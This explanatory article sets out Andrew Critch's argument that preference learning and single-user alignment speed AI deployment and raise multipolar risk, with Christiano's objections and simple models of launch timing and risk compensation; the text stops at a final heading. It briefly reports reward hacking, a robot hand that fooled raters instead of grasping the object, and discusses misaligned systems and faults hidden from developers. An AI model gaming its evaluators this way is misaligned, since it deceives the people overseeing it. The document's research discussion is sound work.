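# The argument that aligning AI with single users raises multipolar risk by speeding deployment

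## Background: alignment, existential safety and learning from human preferences

Research on AI alignment aims to make AI systems do what the people using them want. In November 2020 Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that this work does little to protect humanity from extinction, because its main effect is to bring powerful systems into use sooner. He argued that this leaves society less time to settle rules, including international treaties, for a world in which many people and institutions each run their own AI systems.

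Critch made this argument in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field. He graded ten research areas and gave preference learning, which means learning what people want in a form that can guide an AI system's behaviour, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. He admitted he was somewhat nervous about saying so on that site, where many readers work on alignment because they expect it to lower the risk of extinction. Most of the thinking in the post came from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report he had written with David Krueger earlier that year.

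### Alignment and existential safety

Critch uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean getting an AI system to do what some person or institution wants. A system's principal is the person or institution it acts for. A company or a ministry can be a single principal. Critch and Krueger count an institution as one "human" when it is organised well enough internally for the AI system to treat it as one, and they leave open which real institutions qualify. Getting one system to serve one principal is single-principal alignment, or "single/single" alignment in Critch's shorthand.

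The narrow sense still covers two different goals. A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal wants, and impact alignment if it succeeds. Intent alignment comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what the employer wants. An assistant who is asked to book the hotel nearest to a conference, but books the wrong one because two hotels share a name, has the right intent despite the bad result. A system that pursues good ratings for their own sake has the wrong intent, but will do good work as long as the ratings track the quality of the work. Christiano, who later became Critch's chief opponent in this debate, defined alignment only by what the system tries to do, so an aligned system would try to find out what the right thing is, but might fail.

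Critch defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks as morally grave as human extinction, or graver, which is slightly wider than the earlier report's focus on extinction alone. John Burden and colleagues (2023) adopt nearly the same wording in their history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Unlike alignment, which concerns one system's relationship to its principal, existential safety concerns the outcome for everybody. Every AI system in the world could serve its own principal faithfully and the combined result could still be a disaster, just as cars that all work can form a traffic jam.

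Critch gives two kinds of reason for keeping "alignment" and "existential safety" apart. The first concerns terminology. "Alignment" entered AI research in a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter that, as far as he knows, had nothing to do with extinction, and he expects the technical meaning to prevail as the field grows. People who care about extinction and people who care about obedient software would each be irritated to find their term used for the other topic. His more important reason is that researchers who treat the terms as synonyms stop noticing how solving alignment could create new problems for existential safety.

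Critch and Krueger still call alignment the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent systems into society, and they think more complicated arrangements are very unlikely to go well without it. Critch argues that alignment is inadequate on its own, but his argument depends on the narrow definition. Some people use "alignment" for the whole task of developing AI in line with human values, and in that sense it would be close to a contradiction to say that alignment does not help humanity survive. Critch thinks this broader task matters and deserves a name, but he would rather call it governance.

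### Counting the people and the machines

Critch sorts research areas by the simplest social arrangement to which each applies, counting humans first and AI systems second.

| Humans / AI systems | An everyday case | Areas Critch places there |
|---|---|---|
| Zero / one | An image classifier meets photographs unlike those it learned from | Robustness to unfamiliar data; theory of agents |
| Zero / many | Game-playing programs train against each other | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
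| One / one | A person asks a chatbot to draft a letter | Preference learning; limiting side effects; human-robot interaction; interpretability |
| One / many | A firm runs a fleet of warehouse robots | None of the ten |
| Many / one | A hospital committee oversees one scheduling system | Fairness; computational social choice |
| Many / many | Rival firms' trading programs meet on one exchange | Accountability |

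"Zero humans" means only that researchers can state the problem without mentioning a person. The argument depends mostly on the one/one and many/many rows. Critch and Krueger compare the one/one case to a chief executive delegating to an employee. She has to understand what he can do, explain what she wants, and remain able to stop him if he goes wrong. In the many/many case, there are many executives and many employees, with no common boss.

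It is not always obvious whether to count AI systems as one or several. Critch and Krueger propose a rough test based on communication. A unit counts as separate if information flows freely between its own sensors, processors and actuators but little flows between it and other units. By that test, a thousand copies of the same model, each working for a different customer, would normally count as a thousand systems, even though one company trained them all.

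If a method lets one person delegate effectively to one powerful system, the system's makers have reason to sell copies, competitors have reason to imitate it, and outsiders will want a say in how it is used. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis, and conclude that the many/many case would soon follow success in the one/one case. As an example of the many/many case going wrong, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse in the American stock market that they trace to competing firms' automated trading systems.

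The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" describe how power is distributed. In his 2021 sequel, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch calls a scenario unipolar if it has one AI-enabled superpower and multipolar if it has several. The unipolar case resembles a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able among other things to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be a government or a machine. The glossary entry *Multipolar Scenarios* (2024) on the forum LessWrong uses "multipolar" a little more loosely, requiring only that no single AI or agent take over the world. The present world already meets that definition.

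Multipolar risk is risk from the interaction of many powerful actors and AI systems when none of them controls the whole. It overlaps with the many/many row of the grid but is not the same. If a world government ran a million AI systems, the world would be unipolar, but the government would still have to manage how those systems interact.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

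Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the kind of preference learning at the centre of the later dispute. It is useful because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a model of that feedback, and training the AI against that model.

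Developers usually start with a language model that has learned to continue text from the web. They give it a prompt, say a request to explain the tides to a ten-year-old, and sample two answers. A human rater reads both and marks the better one. Repeating this with many prompts and raters produces a large set of comparisons.

Raters are far too slow to judge every answer that the model will write during training. Developers therefore fit a second network, the reward model, to imitate them. It reads an answer and returns a single number, r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

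P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 2.4 and answer b at 1.4. The gap is 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that a rater will choose a over b is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting adjusts the network so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. In this case, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose a, but if the rater chose b, to which the network gave a probability of only 27%, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. A reward model fitted this way indicates which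 of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is good enough.

In the final stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for straying too far from the starting model. Without this penalty, training tends to produce strange outputs that the reward model overrates. Teams often repeat the whole cycle several times, with new comparisons each round.

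RLHF rewards a model for behavior that raters approve of, which can differ from what people want. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which raters judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of reaching for it, and the raters could not tell the difference. RLHF is thus a technique for pursuing alignment, but it does not guarantee that a model is aligned in either of Critch's senses.

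In their mathematics, Casper and colleagues assume a single human whose desires fit one reward function, but in practice companies pool the judgments of hired raters. OpenAI reported that about half of the raters on one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and it picked raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. The reward model therefore blends the raters' preferences with the company's, and the eventual user may share neither. Critch still classifies preference learning as involving one human and one AI, which describes how people use the product better than how companies make it.

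### The place of preference training today

In 2023, Casper and colleagues called RLHF the primary strategy for fine-tuning language models before release. It has since become one stage among several. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that people now use the term for a family of overlapping approaches. Some of them skip the reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons.

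Lecture slides by Lambert describe roughly what each kind of training contributes. Initial training on text gives the model knowledge and fluency, and instruction tuning then teaches it to answer questions. Preference training makes whole responses richer and more flexible. Training on tasks whose results a computer can check improves performance on those tasks, and can also improve more complex behaviour in which the model acts as an agent.

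For tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, developers have replaced human raters and the reward model with a direct check. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, describes the usual setup. The reward is 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the objective has the same form as in RLHF, including the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

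Many user requests have no reference answer to check a response against. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a third source of reward for such open-ended work, the rubric. Someone writes explicit criteria for a good response, a language model judges the response on each criterion, and the training program combines the verdicts into one score. The weak point is the judge, because the whole reward signal depends on its quality. Developers also write behaviour specifications, which set out how a model should act. Criteria taken from these documents can be used in training in the same way, in which case the developer states the preferences in advance and in prose.

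Preference training has continued alongside all this. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, still includes an RLHF stage, and the released model is the output of that stage. When the team ran this stage on an unfiltered set of prompts, the model's other abilities got noticeably worse, coding most of all. The prompts came from an older collection of human comparisons, but the team used the human judgments only to analyse the data. An existing open reward model supplied every reward during training, so no person compared any of the answers that the new model wrote at this stage.

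## The 2020 ranking and the argument in premises

Critch's argument grew out of *ARCHES*, a report he had written with Krueger five months earlier (Critch and Krueger, 2020). *ARCHES* examined how each of twenty-nine research directions might help humanity survive and how each might backfire. Critch and Krueger thought computer scientists were too used to advertising only the benefits of their work. They remarked that the document would have been very empty if they had kept only the directions with no possible bad effects.

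### Side effects in the ARCHES report

Critch and Krueger list four dangers that apply to any work on single-principal alignment. People might hand over so many tasks that their own abilities wither. Methods that work on weak systems might create false confidence about strong ones. For example, shutting a system down works as a safety measure until the system runs a country's food distribution and switching it off becomes politically impossible. Developers who can control their systems might be more willing to release them, which would worsen a race between rival institutions. And if many such systems come into use before anyone has studied how they interact, the interactions could destabilise society.

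Critch and Krueger explain how useful research could have this last effect by separating the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Suppose someone finds a much better way to get one AI system to serve one principal. The finding helps other researchers, including those who study how many systems interact, because they now understand the individual parts better. But companies can also use it to release systems, each built for its own customers. The world is then suddenly in the many/many case, although none of the designers allowed for the other systems. Critch and Krueger expect this harm if research on many people and many systems fails to keep pace.

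They presented these dangers as possibilities to avoid, and they declined to rank the directions. Their warning about preference learning was unrelated to speed. They wrote that an institution that understood people's preferences precisely could satisfy the short-term ones to win their trust, then exploit that trust later. Critch first explicitly applied the worry about speed to preference learning in November, and gave it a score.

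### How Critch scored ten research areas

Critch scored each area out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety, educational value and neglect. He called the scores entirely subjective and hardly deferred to other researchers' opinions in making them, which he admitted some might find rude. The table lists the areas from most to least helpful, with his scores.

| Research area | What researchers in it try to do | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 → 2030 |
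|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning legible to people | 8 | 6 | 6 → 2 |
| Accountability | Make people answerable for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 | 7 → 5 |
| Computational social choice | Compute group decisions from individual preferences | 7 | 7 | 5 → 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and robots work together | 6 | 7 | 4 → 3 |
| Fairness | Keep automated decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 3 → 2 |
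| Limiting side effects | Stop systems doing unintended damage | 4 | 4 | 5 → 4 |
| Theory of agents | Work out the basic principles of decision-making agents | 3 | 8 | 8 → 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI systems together | 2 | 6 | 4 → 0 |
| Preference learning | Learn what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 → 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | Keep systems working when conditions change | 1 | 4 | 3 → 1 |

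Helpfulness rates what the world, not just safety-minded people, is likely to do with an area's results. Critch lowers the score if others are likely to do harm with them. A researcher who used preference learning solely on a safety project might therefore do more good than its helpfulness score of 1 suggests. Educational value rates what a researcher focused on safety would learn by working in the area. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks the world needs, regardless of how fashionable the area is. He gave preference learning 5 for neglect in 2015 and only 1 in 2020, and expected it to reach 0 by 2030.

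Critch scored only areas in which groups of people, however small, were already working and writing up their results. He did not score intent alignment, the goal Christiano had defined two years before, because there was too little published technical work on it for him to criticise. Critch called it a direction that alignment research could take. The score of 1 therefore does not strictly apply to Christiano's programme, although Critch judges alignment research "in its current technical formulations" in much the same way.

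### The argument in five premises

Critch does not number his premises, but his reasons for the low score amount to this:

1. Progress in preference learning mostly makes AI products more usable.
2. This brings deployment forward more than it makes the deployed systems safer.
3. Earlier deployment leaves society less time to agree on treaties and other rules for AI.
4. The existential risks that are hardest to resolve come from many people and many AI systems interacting.
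5. Companies will do this work anyway, because it pays.

He concludes that further work on preference learning has little direct value for existential safety, and that what remains is its educational value.

The first premise is Critch's view that preference learning will most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to build products they want to use or advertisements they want to click on. He still thinks it is worth studying because it helps with alignment. A machine that does good things for people will probably need to understand what is good for them.

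Premise 2 requires a comparison between speed and safety that Critch does not make for preference learning in the post, where he says only that progress in alignment hastens the release of powerful systems. He makes the comparison for robustness in a later exchange in the comments, writing that slower progress on robustness would delay the release of transformative technology much more than it would improve its safety on the day of release. Christiano disputed the picture of deployment behind this claim. Extending Critch's claim to preference learning is natural, since he gives similar commercial reasons for both areas' low scores, but it is still an inference.

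For the third premise, Critch mentions international treaties governing the use of AI, and says earlier deployment shortens society's "headway" for establishing them. He does not estimate by how much.

The fourth premise depends on how widely developers share their systems. Critch expects economic, social and political pressure on developers to sell them. He admits that he may be wrong and welcomes research on the case where developers keep their systems to themselves, but says he thinks that case is less likely. If one developer had the only powerful system in the world, much would depend on whether that system did what its makers wanted, and work on aligning one AI system with one person would deserve a higher score. A commenter posting as Ofer suggested that Critch should rate such work higher if he came to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

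Critch argued for the fifth premise at more length in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He said that alignment had been an academic backwater while AI made little money, and was taking off because AI had finally become profitable "if you can just get it to do what the customer wants". He counts the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict which films people would like, as an alignment problem. In his account, AI products are sold to individual customers and companies, so there is money in satisfying each of them but no similar reward for getting the AI systems of rival owners to cooperate. He expects work on cooperation to stay neglected, and thinks the problems left unsolved as a result are the most likely to kill us.

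### Little help or net harm

The premises could support either of two conclusions. The weak conclusion is that preference learning does little for existential safety. The strong conclusion is that it does more harm than good. A small formula shows which premises matter for which. Take a single contribution to preference learning. Let b be the existential risk it removes by making deployed systems behave better, and h the existential risk it adds by bringing deployment forward. Let k, between 0 and 1, be the share of the contribution that companies would not soon have supplied themselves. Then:

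net benefit to existential safety = k × (b − h)

The weak conclusion holds if k × b is close to zero, which can happen because either b or k is small. The strong conclusion requires h to be larger than b. Premise 5 is only about k. If a company would have made the same discovery a month later, an academic who publishes it first brings it forward by a month at most, and the good and the harm both shrink in proportion. The premise therefore supports the weak conclusion but not the strong one. The more confident Critch is that industry will do the work anyway, the less harm he can attribute to a researcher who does it first.

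In the post, Critch asserts the weak conclusion, calling contributions to preference learning "not particularly helpful" to existential safety and contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful". He also asserts that h is greater than zero, because faster progress leaves less time for treaties. But he does not say that h exceeds b, and the score does not show whether it does, because the scale has no negative numbers. A 1 could mean that an area does almost nothing, or that it does a good deal of harm along with the good. A reviewer who posts as Raemon complained about this ambiguity after learning that the 3 for the theory of agents was an average of very useful and potentially dangerous applications.

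In a note in the post, Critch compares his worry about alignment to one he had about deep learning in 2011. He came to believe then that deep learning would take off and create a need for a lot of alignment work, which most AI researchers thought premature. He now expected alignment to take off in the 2020s and 2030s and create a need for what he calls "AI civility", which he expected alignment researchers to consider premature. This is a reason to start the civility work early. It would be odd to read it as a reason to stop alignment research, since Critch responded in 2011 by helping to build a community that would think more critically about the future, and he does not suggest that deep learning should have stopped.

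Critch comes closest to the strong conclusion in a reply to Christiano. He wrote that giving everyone AI systems that serve them faithfully does not automatically make society healthier, and "might just hasten progress toward an unhealthy or destructive outcome". He expects that people would fight over what the systems were doing and whether it was fair, and that by default this would raise existential risk. His claim is limited to systems that are not transparent, or whose fairness and benefits to society outsiders cannot see. He proposes designing AI systems to fit into society from the start.

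Elsewhere Critch rejects the strong conclusion, at least as a guide to what people should work on. In the exchange about robustness, he said he was not telling people to fear such research on the grounds that it "shortens timelines". He only thought it had little direct value. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he admitted that he passes over some topics because they would speed up AI deployment, but said he does so more to find neglected work than from fear of building the wrong thing. He had met researchers whose anxiety about accidentally destroying the world made them unproductive, and he did not want to add to it. He would recommend transparency without hesitation to someone indifferent between it and robustness, but he would not hold back someone already keen on robustness.

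Critch thus states the weak conclusion and a mechanism that could do harm. The claim that improving service to single users raises multipolar risk is stronger, and anyone who makes it has to show that the harm from lost time outweighs the benefit from better-behaved systems.

### Why interpretability scores 8

The scores can be used to test the argument. Interpretability, like preference learning, concerns one person and one AI system, and it is commercially useful. Critch expects many companies to find that they cannot improve their products further until they understand them better, so he expects interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 to 2 within ten years. By premises 1 and 2, research that removes such a bottleneck should bring deployment forward. Critch and Krueger had already warned that better tools for looking inside AI systems might let engineers build much more complex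 ones, and then fail on the systems that matter most. Yet interpretability shares the top score of 8, while multi-agent reinforcement learning, which directly studies the interactions among many machines that worry Critch, gets 2.

Neglect does not explain the pattern. In 2020, fairness and robustness both scored 3 for neglect, but fairness scored 6 for helpfulness and robustness scored 1. The theory of agents was the most neglected area, yet it scored only 3 for helpfulness.

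An area's place in the ranking depends mostly on whether its results help people other than the developer and the customer. Critch hopes that interpretability will let outsiders hold designers responsible for the principles built into a system, perhaps before it has done any damage. He thinks its most important use may be between competing institutions and nations, which could more easily make treaties about AI if they could see what one another's systems were doing. He expects multi-agent reinforcement learning to mostly help companies run fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on getting such machines to cooperate could backfire, he thinks, by helping them cooperate at the expense of humans. High-scoring areas help society meet what Critch calls governance demands, meaning social or political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some effect.

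Accountability, computational social choice and fairness all do well by this criterion. Limiting side effects gets a middling 4 because it could in principle protect bystanders, but Critch thinks researchers have mostly studied accidents that harm the system's own user. Deployment speed matters less in the ranking than premises 2 and 3 suggest. Critch will tolerate an area's commercial uses if it also has a valuable enough public use, though he says he might become less excited about interpretability if all the work came to serve commercial or military objectives.

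The 6 for human-robot interaction is one of three scores that are harder to defend. Critch gives it mainly because the work forces AI researchers to think about real people and their vulnerabilities, and he would like most of the field to move into it. He marks robustness down for lacking this benefit to researchers' outlook. But the line between human-robot interaction and preference learning is thin. In June, Critch and Krueger had discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning under preference learning. In this method, the human and the robot both know that the robot is trying to learn the human's goal and help achieve it. In November, Critch listed the 2016 paper that introduced the method as a model of human-robot interaction. He moved at least two other papers between the categories in the same way. The same research thus scores 1 as preference learning or 6 as human-robot interaction,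 although a robot that learns what its owner wants is commercially attractive under either label.

Robustness looks underrated at 1. In discussing the theory of agents, Critch imagines AI systems doing something consequential a million times, such as taking over a task from a person. He calculates that to be just 55% sure that none of these operations leads to disaster, we need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is roughly 0.55. He points out that an operation that was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting may stop being safe as the setting changes. Christiano replied that checking for this is basically what robustness research is for. Critch counts this connection towards the educational value of robustness research, but if a world full of AI systems needs such extreme reliability from each, methods for achieving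 it should have direct value as well.

Preference learning may deserve more than 1 by Critch's own criterion. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, argued this in the comments on Critch's post. Suppose the public demands that AI systems never trick people into believing they are human. Nobody can write that rule as a formula, so developers would have to collect examples of behaviour that does and does not comply, train the system on them, and make sure it complies in new situations. They would do this with human comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, the ordinary tools of preference learning. Shah counted four papers that clearly work on this problem among the six that Critch had listed as good examples of the area. A commenter who posts as William_S added that fairness and social choice would probably need preference learning too, because people's ideas of fairness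 are unlikely to have a simple mathematical form. He could accept a low score only on the ground that companies would make the necessary progress anyway. The argument therefore depends more on premise 5 than the discussion of speed would suggest.

### The direct route from alignment to safety

Critch considers two ways alignment might help humanity survive, and rejects both. Some researchers treat aligning one system with one person as a metaphor for aligning the global effects of AI with human existence. Critch objects that the metaphor leaves out interactions between many parties, where he expects the hardest risks. Others hope to use aligned AI to govern powerful technologies and make the world safer. He thinks this amounts to taking over the world in the name of safety, and that nobody should encourage lots of people to try it.

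In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch described an extreme version of this second plan: invent a superintelligent machine, align it with its creator, and ask it how to organise society. He called this mathematically valid but did not expect it to happen. He thought political tensions would rise as powerful institutions got close to having such a machine, and each would have reason to race to make the machine serve its own values. In the post, he adds that leaving questions of social choice to future AI systems is a terrible idea, because people who had not worked on those questions would be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable.

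Christiano agreed with Critch about plans to take over the world, but thought he had reached that conclusion too quickly, since aligned AI might also help people negotiate or draft agreements. His main objection, in a comment on Critch's post, was that Critch had omitted the standard argument for alignment research. AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than humans. If designers can better control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will behave this way. Christiano called this a direct path for impact, and it doesn't depend on a metaphor or on anyone governing the world.

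The AI researcher Daniel Filan made a similar objection. He presumed that powerful systems are desirable, either for the useful things they can do or for help in regulating other AI. He cited arguments, which he associated with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that such systems are hard to align. Designers may fail to specify the right objective, or the training process may produce a system that pursues a different one. Filan concluded that if such failures could threaten humanity, solutions to alignment are necessary for existential safety, though not sufficient.

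Critch knew of this route. In June, Critch and Krueger had written that preference learning was mainly relevant to preventing disasters in which developers release a powerful system without recognising that it is misaligned. They gave the example of a superintelligent factory manager that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and fills a region of space with them. They cautioned that existing methods might not capture human preferences in enough detail to direct a very powerful system safely, so work on preference learning would reduce existential risk only if it focused on approaches that could scale up.

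Critch also thinks that single misaligned systems pose some danger. In replies to comments, he told Christiano that he put the plurality of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. He told another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, that failures of society as a whole made up the majority of the extinction risk he saw in transformative AI. Both statements leave some probability for misaligned systems. If preference learning could reduce that part, b would be above zero, and he would need another reason to score the area so low.

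Christiano listed several possible reasons and asked which Critch had in mind. Developers might learn to control their systems in any case, or refuse to deploy them until they can. Systems that try to do what their developers want might not be much better than systems that do not. Or other risks might be larger. Critch's reply dealt only with robustness, but the rest of his writing suggests the first reason, which is premise 5. He thinks companies will solve the problem because they cannot sell AI that ignores its customers.

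The commenter Nisan pointed out that this answer assumes any product that passes a company's internal review, and does not immediately attract lawsuits, is also aligned well enough not to end the world. Nisan did not believe alignment was that easy. Shah was more optimistic about commercial incentives, and because of them put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at only 10% if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. That estimate is low compared with some forecasts, but it still leaves a serious risk of catastrophe from the problem that Critch expected industry to solve.

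## Does better alignment make launches earlier or safer?

Premise 2, that progress on alignment brings deployment forward more than it makes systems safer, depends on how developers decide when to launch. Christiano and Critch disagreed about this in their exchange on robustness.

### A single bar or a mix of qualities

Christiano suspected Critch of assuming a fixed deployment threshold, where a developer launches a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability. Under that assumption, reliability research leads to an earlier launch but not a more reliable product. Christiano found it more plausible that developers weigh several qualities together. For example, they might launch when a system's reliability and working speed add up to a certain total. Reliability research would then let a developer launch while the system is still a little slow, and the public would get a more reliable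 product than it otherwise would have.

He asked whether Critch rejected this picture or just thought the benefit was small compared with other risks. Critch rejected it. He considers reliability so dominant in decisions about real-world technology that it feels "roughly-correct to treat it as the only factor".

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system's reliability is 60 points today and rises by 5 points a year, and its developer will launch at 90. The launch comes in year 6. If a research result adds 5 points at once, the launch moves to year 5, and reliability at launch is still 90.

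Suppose instead that the developer also counts speed, which starts at 40 points and rises by 10 a year. It launches when the speed and reliability scores add up to 190. Without the research result, the launch also comes in year 6. With the result, it comes after 5.67 years, when reliability is 93.3. The product launches only four months earlier and is more reliable than it would have been without the result.

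Customers may also insist on a minimum level of each quality. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 economic model of competing developers, gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both very capable and very safe. If reliability has to reach 90 and speed has to reach 110, the developer has to wait until year 7 for speed, even if reliability improves faster. The research result then doesn't change the launch date, and the whole gain goes into a better product.

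| Launch rule | Extra 5 points of reliability? | Launch year | Reliability at launch | Speed at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 90 | No | 6 | 90 | 100 |
| Reliability reaches 90 | Yes | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| The two add up to 190 | No | 6 | 90 | 100 |
| The two add up to 190 | Yes | 5.67 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Reliability reaches 90 and speed reaches 110 | No | 7 | 95 | 110 |
| Reliability reaches 90 and speed reaches 110 | Yes | 7 | 100 | 110 |

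Christiano's rule has a simple general form. Let r and s be the yearly growth of reliability and speed, and let g be the gain from research. The gain brings the launch forward by g / (r + s) years. In that time reliability would have grown by r × g / (r + s), and the product loses this growth by launching early. What remains of the gain on launch day is:

g × s / (r + s)

The share of the gain kept as reliability is therefore the growth rate of speed divided by the sum of both growth rates, here 10/15, or two-thirds. If speed has stopped improving, the share is zero, and Christiano's rule gives Critch's result. The share also shrinks if companies are already improving reliability quickly, as premise 5 suggests, but the launch then moves earlier by a smaller amount.

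The weights matter too. If the developer counts each point of reliability nine times as heavily as a point of speed, the share falls to about 18%, and the launch comes about ten months earlier. So Critch's argument requires reliability to carry most of the weight and to be what the developer is waiting for, but it doesn't have to be the only factor. Neither Critch nor Christiano tried to estimate the weights or the growth rates in their exchange.

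If developers always launched at a fixed threshold, the research would add nothing to safety at launch and would only leave society less time before it, so it would do net harm. This is a stronger conclusion than Critch wants. One way to avoid it is to count the effects after launch. In the first example, if the developer keeps improving the product at the same pace, its reliability in year 6 is 95 instead of 90. The research exposes society to a system at 90 for a year when that system would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory, but it gives society a better system in every later year. Critch's comparison leaves out this later benefit because it stops at the date of release.

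### Faults that the developer cannot see

All these rules assume that the developer can measure reliability. Nisan's objection, that a product can pass internal review and still be dangerously misaligned, is about faults that the developer's measurements miss. If a method fixes only the visible faults, the product launches earlier with the hidden ones still in it, which is worse than any outcome in the table. Fixing the hidden faults does not change the launch date, because the developer was not waiting for that, so the whole gain is in safety.

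Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for some alignment research than for the rest. RLHF mostly improves what raters can see. There is a stronger case that methods for finding faults no customer or reviewer would notice are worth working on even if Critch is right about thresholds. They could even delay a launch by uncovering a problem that the developer feels obliged to fix.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that when researchers turn a safety goal into a metric and try to raise the score, as they usually do, they can bring on AI risks sooner without making AI safer overall. It recommends judging work by whether it improves safety relative to general capabilities.

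Hidden faults are a particular problem with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before deployment cannot cover everything an agent might do, because its designers want it to work in situations they have not listed. Thorough tests of long tasks also cost more than most organisations deploying agents can afford. A company that believes its agent has reached X may therefore be wrong.

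Nisan suggested that alignment research could lead to a higher threshold, because once better techniques exist, the public can more credibly demand that companies stop selling products that do things "literally no one wants". Critch also says that research helps governance by showing that a demand is feasible. In the first example, suppose a regulator learns of the 5-point gain and raises the minimum from 90 to 95. The launch stays in year 6 and the product keeps the entire gain, whereas if the minimum stayed at 90, the research would not make the product any safer at launch.

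### When safety work makes a bad launch possible

A developer may also fully understand the risk and still accept more of it than society should. If a launch goes well, the developer collects much of the profit, but a catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who would have lived later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this shared hazard from the discounting of future rewards and the contest for the prize, which also influence the decision to race.

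Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer will launch a system if the chance of catastrophe is at most 2%, while society should accept no more than 0.1%. The system's risk is 5%, so the developer doesn't launch it. Safety researchers then cut the risk to 1.9%. The system is now much safer, but the developer launches it, so the risk it poses to the world rises from zero to 1.9%. Every further cut helps, but until the risk falls to 0.1%, the world would have been better off without the launch.

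This worry is most serious if AI systems seem safe until they suddenly become dangerous. Modest progress on alignment would then make a series of weaker products profitable and lead their makers to believe that the next one is safe too. If systems become dangerous gradually, partial progress reduces the damage at every stage. The example also assumes that the 5% system would not otherwise have been launched. If a less cautious rival would have released something similar, the researchers did much less harm, or none.

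Economists call the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer risk compensation. The forum essay *Notes on risk compensation* cites Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, though many later studies have found little or no such effect. The essay applies the idea to an AI developer with no rivals. After others have done the safety work, the developer chooses how capable a system to launch.

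Let C be the capability of the system and S the amount of safety work. The essay assumes that the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so capability lowers it and safety work raises it. The developer gets C + k if all goes well and 0 in a catastrophe, where k is the value it places on life without the new AI. Its expected payoff is:

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

If S is larger than k, the developer does best by choosing C = S − k. If k is zero, C equals S, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−1), about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. This resembles Critch's fixed threshold, except that the developer uses the gain to build a more powerful system instead of launching earlier. If k is positive, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely, because a developer that would have launched nothing now finds the risk worth taking.

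The result changes once extra capability adds no value. The table shows the results of the essay's formula with k = 1 and a ceiling of 3 on useful capability, both chosen for illustration.

| Safety work (S) | Capability launched (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

The essay finds a similar pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers had little to gain from riskier flights.

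The sharp fall in the table comes partly from the formula, which the essay presents as one convenient choice. It also requires a developer that is holding back a lot for safety. A commenter doubted that AI companies were doing so. If they aren't, they have little restraint to give up, and safety work reduces risk as usual. The essay's author agreed that companies showed little restraint at the time but expected more as systems came to offer larger benefits and dangers. The author suggests that RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models, but doesn't try to measure this effect.

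### Rivals and risk compensation

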